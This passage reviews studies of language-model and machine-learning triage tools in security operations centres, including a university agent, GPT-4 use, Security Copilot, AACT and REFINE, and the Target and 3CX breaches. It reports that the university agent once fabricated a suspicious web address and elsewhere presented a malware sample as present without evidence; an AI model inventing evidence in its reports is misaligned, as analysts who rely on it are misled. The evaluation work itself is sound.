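Experiments with prepared alerts can't show how analysts use a tool on an ordinary shift. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) points out that many evaluations of language-model tools measure the system's performance but not how the tools change analysts' work and decisions. A few studies have followed analysts in working centres or examined their ticket records. These studies cover real alerts, for which researchers rarely know the right answer.

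### An agent built inside a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 14 months inside the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers, both doctoral students, joined as tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week. Judging alerts took little of the analysts' time. They spent much of a shift copying a value from one system, pasting it into the next and waiting for the result.

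The researchers built a language-model agent, the Companion, to do this part of the job. It looks up the outside address in threat databases, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, and traces that machine to a device and its owner. It then drafts a report in the centre's usual format, with a verdict and a recommended action. Its tools are read-only, so it can search logs but can't close a ticket or disable an account. The language model runs on a machine inside the SOC, so ticket data stays within the university.

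For the last four months, the researchers let other analysts use the Companion. The centre's managers chose experienced people to reduce the chance that someone would overlook an error, so the results may not apply to beginners. Use was voluntary. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion, and three of them ran 100 of these. The researchers then compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

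### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts reused some or all of the Companion's text on 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). On 20 tickets they pasted nearly the whole draft and changed only the recommendation. So they often accepted the evidence but rejected the conclusion, which is what showing the evidence is meant to allow.

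The median draft was 96.7% similar to the final report, but even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50% because they mentioned the same addresses and machines.

The paper's counts imply the following verdicts:

| Companion's draft | Analyst filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

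Analysts made the verdict less severe on 34 tickets and more severe on two. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts, which are the ones that could hide a missed attack. These verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody independently re-examined the university's tickets, and analysts in the phishing trial accepted nearly half of an agent's wrong benign verdicts. Even if an expert had confirmed all 38, an agent that gets one benign verdict in 13 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting 38 right in a row.

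On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the Companion. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that tells computers their own public address. The detection rule fired because data-stealing malware also uses such services, and the alert linked to a known sample of that malware as background. The Companion reported the sample as if it were on the computer, although it had found no matching activity there.

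In four of the other cases, a firewall had already blocked suspicious traffic from large cloud providers' addresses. The Companion classified the traffic as malicious, while analysts closed the tickets as benign because nothing had got through. Both verdicts are defensible, but a model trained on the analysts' labels could learn that the traffic itself is harmless, and then classify the same traffic as benign where no firewall blocks it.

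### Fifteen tunnel alerts

Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single detection rule. The rule detects web addresses that Cloudflare, an internet services company, generates for tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on a private network reachable from outside. Attackers use tunnels to control hacked machines, but it is also normal for students to set them up on a university network.

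None of the Companion's tools could show how common this was. Banstola and colleagues attribute the problem to a missing base rate rather than poor reasoning. Analysts could supply that rate from experience, but knowing that most tunnels are harmless doesn't show which ones are. If an attacker opened a tunnel on the same network, analysts would get the same alert and might well close it for the same reason.

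A good correction would use information the Companion can already look up. For example, an analyst could tell it to treat tunnels as ordinary on students' own devices but flag any on a university server. Analysts' corrections were not always this narrow. One analyst told the Companion that nothing under the university's domain name was malicious, which would also lead it to dismiss alerts about a hacked university web server.

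On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. They often had good reason to, but the closed tickets then look the same as ones with clear evidence, including in any data later used to train a model.

### One request for an explanation

Analysts rarely questioned the Companion directly. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the researchers counted none of the analysts' messages after the opening request as interventions. They counted 31 interventions on the other 17 tickets, including six demands for raw evidence, five requests for a different format or length, and four complaints that the Companion had skipped a step. An analyst asked the Companion to explain its method or source on only one ticket.

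The study recorded only one fabrication, which an analyst appears to have exposed by asking where a web address had come from. The Companion had named the address as suspicious in its draft on a tunnel alert. The address fitted the rule's pattern, but it wasn't in the alert or in anything the tools had returned. On two other tickets the Companion called a tool incorrectly, and those failures were visible, but nothing in the draft distinguished the invented address from a real one. The researchers had the raw tool results and could look for other inventions, but the paper doesn't say that they traced every claim in every draft.

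Analysts may have checked more than their messages show. They could see each search and its raw result on screen, and they added at least one screenshot of their own to 51 reports. On 12 tickets, they filled in details about a device, user or message that the Companion had failed to find. They also reran 14 tickets from the start, nine of them with different standing instructions. Fixing the report or rerunning the case was probably quicker than trying to correct the agent through messages.

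The paper states that no analyst added an action the Companion had not recommended. Yet one analyst told the Companion to "change the report to block trycloudflare", the tunnel service. The drafts and final reports may therefore agree partly because analysts had already influenced some of the drafts.

Analysts discarded the draft's text on 4 of the 17 tickets where they intervened, compared with 6 of the other 91. They probably intervened on harder tickets, so the difference doesn't show that their messages made the drafts worse. But the study provides little evidence that correcting the Companion in conversation made bad drafts usable.

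### Screenshots that made evidence checkable

The first version of the Companion reported its lookup results as text. They were correct, but analysts were reluctant to use them, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. On 28 May, the researchers added a feature that opens the web page behind each lookup and attaches a screenshot to the draft. The language model writes the text but can't produce the image, so the analyst can see that the result came from the outside service.

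In the four weeks before this change, analysts ran three tickets through the Companion, about 1% of the centre's total. In the last four weeks recorded, they used it on 48% of tickets. After the change, they kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of the tickets. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easy to check.

Three tickets are far too few for a before-and-after comparison, though. Over the same months, analysts got used to the tool, some left and one joined, and the researchers improved the report layout. The screenshots may also have saved analysts work rather than increased their trust. The centre's analysts always attached screenshots to their reports, so before the change, anyone using the Companion still had to visit each page to take them.

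A screenshot proves what a lookup returned, but not that the lookup was relevant. In the case of the Windows computer, even a genuine screenshot of the malware sample's page would not have connected the sample with that computer.

### Instructions that analysts wrote themselves

Analysts could edit the Companion's standing instructions, which set the order of its searches, when to abandon a line of inquiry, and how to lay out the report. Unlike a message about one ticket, these corrections carried over to later tickets. Analysts could save several versions of the instructions and switch between them without a developer's help.

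| Instructions in use | Tickets | Median similarity of draft to final report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with revised layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the more analysts shape the Companion's behaviour, the more comfortable they become trusting its output. The figures fit that conclusion, but there may be a simpler explanation. The revised default, in the middle row, changed only the layout, not the searches or reasoning, yet similarity was already 94.2%. Analysts may mostly have been glad not to reformat the report. Those who wrote their own instructions may also have been the keenest users to begin with, and the study did not measure trust separately.

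High similarity could even hide a harmful instruction. Some of the centre's analysts stop checking an outside address once they find an ordinary explanation for the traffic, such as a routine software update. If the Companion's instructions included that habit, its reports would be shorter and need less editing, even when an attacker had disguised traffic as an update.

### How much time the Companion saved

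The three regular users closed their tickets in median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. In earlier interviews, the first had estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes without the Companion, and the second had estimated 10 to 20 minutes. The third had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues estimated a time saving of 30–50% from these figures and later interviews.

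The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working. But the baseline comes from analysts' own estimates, and analysts chose which tickets to run. The third analyst's median time is also well above their estimate for a routine ticket. Novices in Microsoft's Security Copilot trial estimated time savings far above the measured difference, so the 30–50% figure is weak evidence of the real saving.

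The analysts clearly liked the tool. One said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This reliance is a good sign that the tool is useful, but it is also a worry in a centre that trains students, who may later work somewhere without it.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The 45 analysts, all volunteers, started with an empty text box instead of a finished draft. The data came from centres in Ireland and Canada, according to *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a press release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency that worked on the analysis.

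Most conversations were short. About 31% of the queries were about commands, and analysts typically wanted to know what a command did. In another 22%, analysts asked for help with writing, such as making an incident description clearer, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious", in only about 4% of queries.

Singh and colleagues take the 4% as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations, and advise designers to show evidence without a verdict by default. The figure isn't enough to support that conclusion. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the centre's systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential information. It could explain a command but couldn't check whether an administrator had scheduled it, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict. Its answers to questions about commands also often pointed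 out suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps, so analysts may have got an opinion without requesting one. At the university, where the agent could search the logs, analysts kept two-thirds of the verdicts it offered.

A few people sent most of the queries. One analyst sent about 600, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. Thirteen used the tool for only a month or two. One of them stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped immediately after GPT-4 refused a request, but most showed no sign of frustration. Two longer-term users kept using it despite apparent errors. The number of active analysts rose from 4 in the first month to 25 in February 2024, so some evidently found it worth using.

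The study didn't measure trust or time saved, although CSIRO says in its press release that this way of working "builds trust, and frees up time". Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether analysts made better or faster decisions. Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, also analysed ten months of voluntary use at a major security provider. This was apparently the same trial, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds at a second company. In its next phase, CSIRO plans to use two years of data and include analysts' accounts of their experience.

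### Security Copilot and faster resolution

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), a Microsoft study of live operations, compared incident resolution times at 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot with those at 88 that did not. The researchers matched each adopter to a non-adopter with a similar estimated chance of adopting, based on facts such as industry, country and number of Microsoft security licences. The data covered 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. Resolution time ran from when an analyst first opened an incident to when someone marked it as resolved.

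Their method, difference in differences, compares the change at adopters with the change at non-adopters over the same period:

reduction = 1 − (adopters' time after / before) / (non-adopters' time after / before)

Suppose non-adopters' average time rose from 60 to 66 minutes while adopters' fell from 60 to 46. The estimated reduction would be 30%, although adopters' own times fell by only 23%. The method assumes that without Copilot, both groups' times would have changed by the same proportion.

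| Time since adoption | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 3% slower | 0.82 |
| Second month | 13% faster | 0.40 |
| Third month onwards | 30% faster | 0.049 |

Only the last result is statistically significant, and only barely, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to about 51%. Most of the paper's alternative analyses give similar estimates but are not significant at the usual 5% level. Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations needed time to learn how to use the tool. The mix of organisations may also have changed, because those that adopted late in the six-month window had no third month of data.

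Adopters could have differed from the start in ways that matching didn't capture. As Bono and colleagues acknowledge, a centre may buy Copilot because its budget has grown, and the same budget could pay for more analysts. The organisations that expected to gain most were also the most likely to buy it. The researchers also kept only adopters that had used Copilot at least 200 times, which probably excluded some that tried it and found it unhelpful. Lowering the minimum to 100 gave a similar estimate but left the same problem.

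The data record when someone closed an incident but not whether closing it was right, so even a real 30% gain wouldn't show that analysts made better decisions. A team that became careless would also look faster. The main analysis left out incidents that took more than 12 hours, which probably include many of the most serious ones. Extending the limit to two days gave a similar result.

### AACT: learning from past triage

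The Companion and Security Copilot leave the decision on each alert to an analyst, but other deployed systems can close alerts themselves. TechInformed reports that Google's triage agent supports automatic closure, while analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". Closing an alert can also have a high impact if the alert is real.

Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' networks, uses a system called AACT to close alerts before they reach analysts. As Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, explain, it predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, mainly from what analysts did with similar ones. For each type of alert, it calculates

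investigation rate = alerts investigated / alerts that analysts have dealt with

over the past day, week and month, both for the customer concerned and for all customers. It also calculates a rate for each user, machine or address that the alert names, and uses the highest.

Suppose analysts investigated 2 of a customer's last 40 failed-login alerts. That 5% rate favours closing the next one. But if yesterday's only alert about the same employee's account led to an investigation, the account's one-day rate is 100%, which raises the score. A set of decision trees combines these rates with a few other facts, such as the time since the customer last had this type of alert.

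Analysts see a score from 0 to 10, with the facts that influenced it most. They can understand each fact but can't read the combination of trees that produces the score, so this is a post-hoc explanation with unusually clear inputs. It resembles the track record that participants in the Norwegian study asked for, but it doesn't show why a particular alert might be an attack.

An analyst's new decision updates the rates within about five minutes, so both corrections and mistakes take effect without retraining. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions by experienced analysts, or to decisions that several analysts have made independently. The second idea seems safer, since Moosmann and colleagues found that an experienced analyst could give some of the weakest explanations.

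New types of alert are another difficulty. If analysts have never dealt with a type, AACT sets its rate to zero, the same value as for a type they always dismiss. The other inputs can partly distinguish the two. Turcotte and colleagues mention a more principled option, which is to start from a prior estimate. One way to do this is to add m imaginary alerts with the average investigation rate r:

adjusted rate = (investigated + m × r) / (dealt with + m)

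A new type would then start at the average, about 13% in Sophos's data, and move away from it as analysts made decisions.

On a public dataset of simulated attacks, AACT missed 9% of the attack alerts. Filtering by a single readable number, the proportion of earlier alerts of the same type that were malicious, missed 12% while removing as many alerts. The simulated labels were more reliable than real analysts' would be, but a small centre might get much of the benefit from that number alone.

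### How Sophos could know what AACT missed

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. By the usual definition, it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation. That is about 6,000 alerts if analysts investigate 13% of all alerts, as in the paper's dataset. If the rate is instead the share of closed alerts that needed investigation, the total is about 26,000. The paper also reports less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

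Sophos can estimate the rate because it sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. It doesn't train the model on alerts that AACT closed, because that would treat the model's own verdicts as confirmed.

The sample gives each type of alert similar representation, which helps to find errors on rare types but makes the overall error rate harder to estimate. Suppose AACT closes 100,000 alerts of a common type, 0.1% of them wrongly, and 1,000 of a rare type, 5% of them wrongly. Equal samples from each would show an error rate of about 2.6%, while the true rate is 0.15%. Weighting the results would correct this, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers did so. It also doesn't say whether the analysts who checked the sample could see AACT's low score, which might have made them more likely to agree with it.

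Turcotte and colleagues report that, in all but two cases, the security events behind the missed alerts also triggered other alerts that AACT classified correctly. Both exceptions were found later and resulted from analysts' labelling errors. These results cover only known misses, because for alerts outside the sample, Sophos depends on another alert or a customer report to reveal a miss.

The paper rates the risk from sophisticated attackers as low, because they would have to keep tricking analysts into labelling malicious activity as benign. But an attacker could more easily choose activity that the customer's analysts already dismiss, such as port scanning at a company whose own scanner sets off alerts every day.

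### REFINE: instructions learned from analysts' decisions

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language-model agent. The system, developed at the Chinese technology company Baidu, uses 100 past alerts and analysts' decisions on them to draft triage instructions for the agent, then revises the instructions in response to errors. It accepts instructions only if the agent catches every threat among the 100 alerts when following them. If no instructions meet this standard, analysts continue to handle the alerts.

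The researchers tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each of four types from a large company's SOC. They used stored records rather than a live queue. The paper's averages over three runs imply these results:

| Type of alert | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0 of 66 | 34% |
| Stolen password data | 0 of 19 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 0 of 5 | 98% |
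| Suspicious programs | about 12 of 60 | 76% |

For suspicious programs, the hardest type of alert, the agent caught all 40 threats among the past alerts but missed about a fifth of the later threats. REFINE had selected the instructions because the agent missed no past threats when using them, so that perfect record was a poor predictor of later performance. Two other methods of rewriting instructions did worse, missing 42% and 51% of the later threats. But the same agent with no learned instructions missed only 23%, so REFINE improved detection little for this type of alert.

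Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect recall on past alerts doesn't guarantee perfect recall on future ones. They propose checking a sample of closed alerts after deployment and rebuilding the instructions as soon as they find a missed threat. They would use only recent decisions to rebuild them, since an address that once required escalation may be harmless after the company blocks it.

In these results, a threat is any alert that analysts escalated. If they dismissed an alert about a real attack and the agent closed it too, the test would count the agent's decision as correct.

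## Breaches in which correct alerts were dismissed

An analyst who dismisses an alert overrules the detector. Usually nobody learns whether the analyst was right, but a large breach can make this clear. Security software flagged the attackers' malware at the American retailer Target in 2013 and at 3CX, a maker of office phone software, in 2023. In both cases, people decided that the alerts needed no further action, and outsiders later revealed the attacks.

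An analyst may wrongly dismiss an alert because it gives too little reason to act, or because the analyst lacks a fact that would change the verdict. An organisation may also fail to act on an alert that somebody judged correctly. A better explanation can supply a missing reason, and sometimes a missing fact, but it can't make an organisation act.

### Twelve days at Target

The attackers apparently got into Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the tills to copy card details, and more malware on a server to send the data out. Most of the dates below come from *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff. *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2014), by Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan, gives the dates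 of the break-in and of the company's response.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter the network |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour involving a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install the malware for sending out data, and a FireEye detector raises alerts about the same server |
| 2 December | Stolen data starts to leave the network |
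| 2–3 December | Attackers update the malware twice, setting off more FireEye alerts |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes the malware from nearly all its tills |

The attackers took about 40 million card records and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Based on these dates, Target had two days after the first FireEye alerts to stop the data from leaving. It learned of the theft 12 days after those alerts.

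Target's security staff in Bangalore received the alerts of 30 November and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation summarised in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. The Star Tribune, citing the same investigation, adds that both teams had the addresses of the servers where the thieves planned to send the data.

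Accounts differ on how Target's security team in Minneapolis responded to the alerts. Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote that the team didn't react. Target's spokeswoman said that the team had "evaluated and acted upon" the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Target had a workload problem if nobody considered the alerts, but if someone considered and dismissed them, that person wrongly overruled correct alerts.

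Target's version is probably the better evidence on this point, because the company could consult its own records, while the Senate staff relied on press reports and outside experts. It was also an awkward admission for Target to make with dozens of possible lawsuits pending. But the statement is vague. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes it as referring to "a small amount of their activity", which may not mean the FireEye alerts. The statement also doesn't specify what action the team took.

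### Why nobody followed up

The FireEye alerts had the generic name "malware.binary". Two outside experts who had used FireEye's product told reporters that such alerts rarely excite security staff because they come with little information. Bloomberg described the alerts as urgent, so the analysts probably saw a high severity rating with little explanation.

Target's analysts also had many other alerts to judge. Mulligan testified that Target logged more than a billion activities a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred events for the SOC. Analysts then opened dozens of cases. They therefore seem to have closed most events at the first review, and were presumably right to do so in most cases. The outside experts guessed that Target received hundreds of alerts like the FireEye ones every day. That is probably too high, since Mulligan's few hundred events came from all the company's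 tools.

Some useful context was available. Symantec's software had flagged the same server two days earlier, and FireEye's software had extracted the outside addresses from the malware. But the attackers had disguised their program as a legitimate IT management product, so its name might have reassured anyone who checked it only quickly. The public accounts don't establish whether anyone in Minneapolis connected the two products' detections.

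There is also some evidence of an organisational failure. Bangalore was right to pass the alerts on, but no effective action followed. Mulligan says in the transcript of the Senate Commerce Committee hearing, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), that different parts of the security team reported to several executives. That could have slowed a response, but nobody at the hearing linked it to these alerts.

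Target had also switched off FireEye's automatic malware deletion. Outside experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because a wrong deletion could halt email and web traffic. Alahmadi and colleagues also describe this as common among centres that distrust their tools. Target's decision was defensible, but it left the analysts' judgement as the main protection against this malware.

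A better explanation would probably have helped at Target, though this is an inference. The alert could have shown that an unknown program was set up to send files to certain outside addresses, and that antivirus software had flagged the same server on 28 November, instead of "malware.binary". An analyst could then have checked whether the company had a reason to send files to those addresses. The explanation would have made little difference if nobody in Minneapolis had the time or authority to disconnect the server.

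The attackers set off more alerts on 2 and 3 December, which gave Target another chance to respond. But a system that learns from analysts, such as Sophos's AACT, might have treated the first dismissal as a reason to close the later alerts, especially if they had the same generic name.

### The clean scan at 3CX

Attackers inserted malicious code into 3CX's desktop app, and it reached the company's customers through a routine update. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government advisory, describes the app as digitally signed. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the malicious code was already in the app when 3CX released it, so the signature didn't show that the app was harmless.

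Huntress, a security company, dates the first malicious updates to 22 March 2023. SentinelOne, which sells software that protects individual computers, saw a surge in detections the same day, according to Doncaster Chamber's *IMPORTANT SECURITY ALERT*. IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator* reports that SentinelOne's software reacted to the app's behaviour and quarantined the installers by default.

Some customers then asked on 3CX's user forum why their phone app had disappeared. TechTarget reports that the moderators appeared to treat the disappearance as SentinelOne's error and told customers to contact SentinelOne. However, only 3CX could inspect how it had built the app.

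3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, also saw an antivirus alert that week. He told CyberScoop (*‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*) that security products flagged the app "quite frequently", so the company didn't take the alert very seriously. Staff uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. None flagged it, "so we just left it at that", Galea said.

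The security company CrowdStrike reported the attack on Wednesday 29 March. 3CX confirmed a security issue the next day, as ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* reports. By then, SentinelOne's product had been blocking the app for about a week. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of people had probably downloaded the infected update.

### Why the scan was weak evidence

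3CX did check the alert, but a clean scan is weak evidence against new malware. Suppose one in 100 antivirus warnings about a company's own app is correct, and the scanning engines never flag a harmless file. If the engines detect 90% of malware, a clean scan lowers the chance that the warning is correct from 1% to 0.1%. If they detect only 5% of malware this new, the chance falls only to 0.95%.

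These percentages are invented, but the difference between them matters. SentinelOne's product had reacted to what the app did on a computer, and a clean scan of the file doesn't refute that. 3CX had also scanned its code before release, and Apple had checked the Mac version for malware, but neither found anything. If all three checks looked for known malware, they could all have missed this attack for the same reason, so the three clean results may be weaker evidence than they seem.

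The scan result may also depend on which file 3CX uploaded. In its first public statement, 3CX still called the main program legitimate, and Sophos (2023) quotes the company as blaming a library bundled with it. A scan of the main program alone could have come back clean even if the library would have been flagged.

3CX seems to have dismissed the alert mainly because it lacked a crucial piece of context, that somebody had tampered with part of its app. Analysts regularly ask for more context, but the context 3CX did have was misleading. The app came from a known supplier, had a valid signature and had often set off false alarms. An analyst at a customer would have had much the same reasons to dismiss the alert.

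The other two causes are harder to assess. The public accounts don't show how much of SentinelOne's evidence reached Galea, so it is unclear whether the alert gave enough reason to act. Some customers raised a sound concern and the forum moderators deflected it, which is partly an organisational failure. 3CX's forum now has a section for such reports, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*.

A better explanation could have helped somewhat, though this is also an inference. An alert that named the library and described its suspicious behaviour would have given 3CX something specific to compare with its own source code. However, Huntress found that the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, so an explanation could not have mentioned that contact during the first week. It would have been more useful to require 3CX to compare the released files with a trusted copy before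 dismissing a warning about its own app.

Automatic action worked better at 3CX's customers than human judgement did at 3CX. Wherever SentinelOne's product quarantined the app, the customer lost a phone program for a few days but avoided running the malware. An exception for all files signed by 3CX would have removed that protection. Even automatic removal didn't protect customers completely. Thick (2023), in *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert*, writes that SentinelOne's product flagged the app for an Australian IT provider on Sunday night and often uninstalled it. The app still spread among the provider's clients for about 40 hours from Tuesday.

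### What an AI agent might have done

In the opinion piece *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. People dismissed the alerts in that breach, so it can't show how often agents would make the same mistake. But the comparison is reasonable, because triage agents also look up file fingerprints in threat databases. An agent that checked the 3CX app this way in its first week could have got the same clean result and written a persuasive summary of it.

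ReAct, one of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, had this weakness. AIDA's rule against closing an alert only because a search found nothing would have suited the 3CX case, but AIDA could still have failed if it had accepted the valid signature as positive evidence that the app was harmless.

An agent might have done better at Target, because searching for other alerts about the same server is routine work for an agent. It would have found Symantec's detection if both products sent their alerts to the same place, but an analyst would still have had to act on the result. If the agent had called the alert benign, human review would not have been a reliable safeguard, since analysts in the phishing trial missed nearly half of the attacks labeled benign.

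### Which mistakes become public

Case reports like these can show how a correct alert fails to stop an attack. A centre can test its analysts or an agent on a similar case by giving them an alert called only "malware.binary", adding to the logs an earlier detection on the same server, and checking whether they find that detection.

The reports can't show how often analysts wrongly dismiss alerts. If Target's analysts dismissed 250 events a day, which is roughly consistent with Mulligan's description, they dismissed about 91,000 a year. One famous breach is compatible with an error rate of one in 10,000, which would mean about nine wrong dismissals a year, or one in 1,000, which would mean about 91.

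Hindsight also makes the right decision look easier than it was, because investigators knew which alerts mattered, while the analysts had to choose among hundreds. Spending half an hour on each of the 250 dismissed events would have taken 125 hours a day, or about 16 analysts working eight-hour shifts. John Strand, one of the outside experts, thought it unfair to call Target incompetent, given the number of alerts. The workload doesn't excuse the decision, since the repeated alerts and Symantec's detection made this server stand out, but it is a reason not to require analysts to investigate every alert.

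The cases that become public are also unusual. Outsiders exposed both of these attacks, and both affected huge numbers of people. A company has little reason to publicize an alert it correctly dismissed or an attack an analyst stopped on the first day, and it can't report an attack that nobody noticed. If it privately discovers that it wrongly dismissed an alert, it has good legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet.

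At the Senate hearing, committee chairman John Rockefeller said that federal agents had told more than 3,000 companies in the previous year that they had been hacked. Laws in 46 states required companies to notify people about certain data breaches, but a notice to customers does not have to explain which alerts the analysts dismissed.

Counts of breaches can omit intrusions that the victim doesn't call breaches. Wallace Loh, the president of the University of Maryland, told the Senate Commerce Committee about two attacks on the university. The first exposed the records of more than 300,000 people. In the second, the intruder had access to far more information, but the university didn't call it a breach because the intruder had published only one person's data.

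A security centre's full list of incidents is a better guide to how often correct alerts are dismissed than a collection of well-known breaches. The Illinois centre's list is short, but it includes attacks that set off no relevant network alert, so analysts had none to dismiss.
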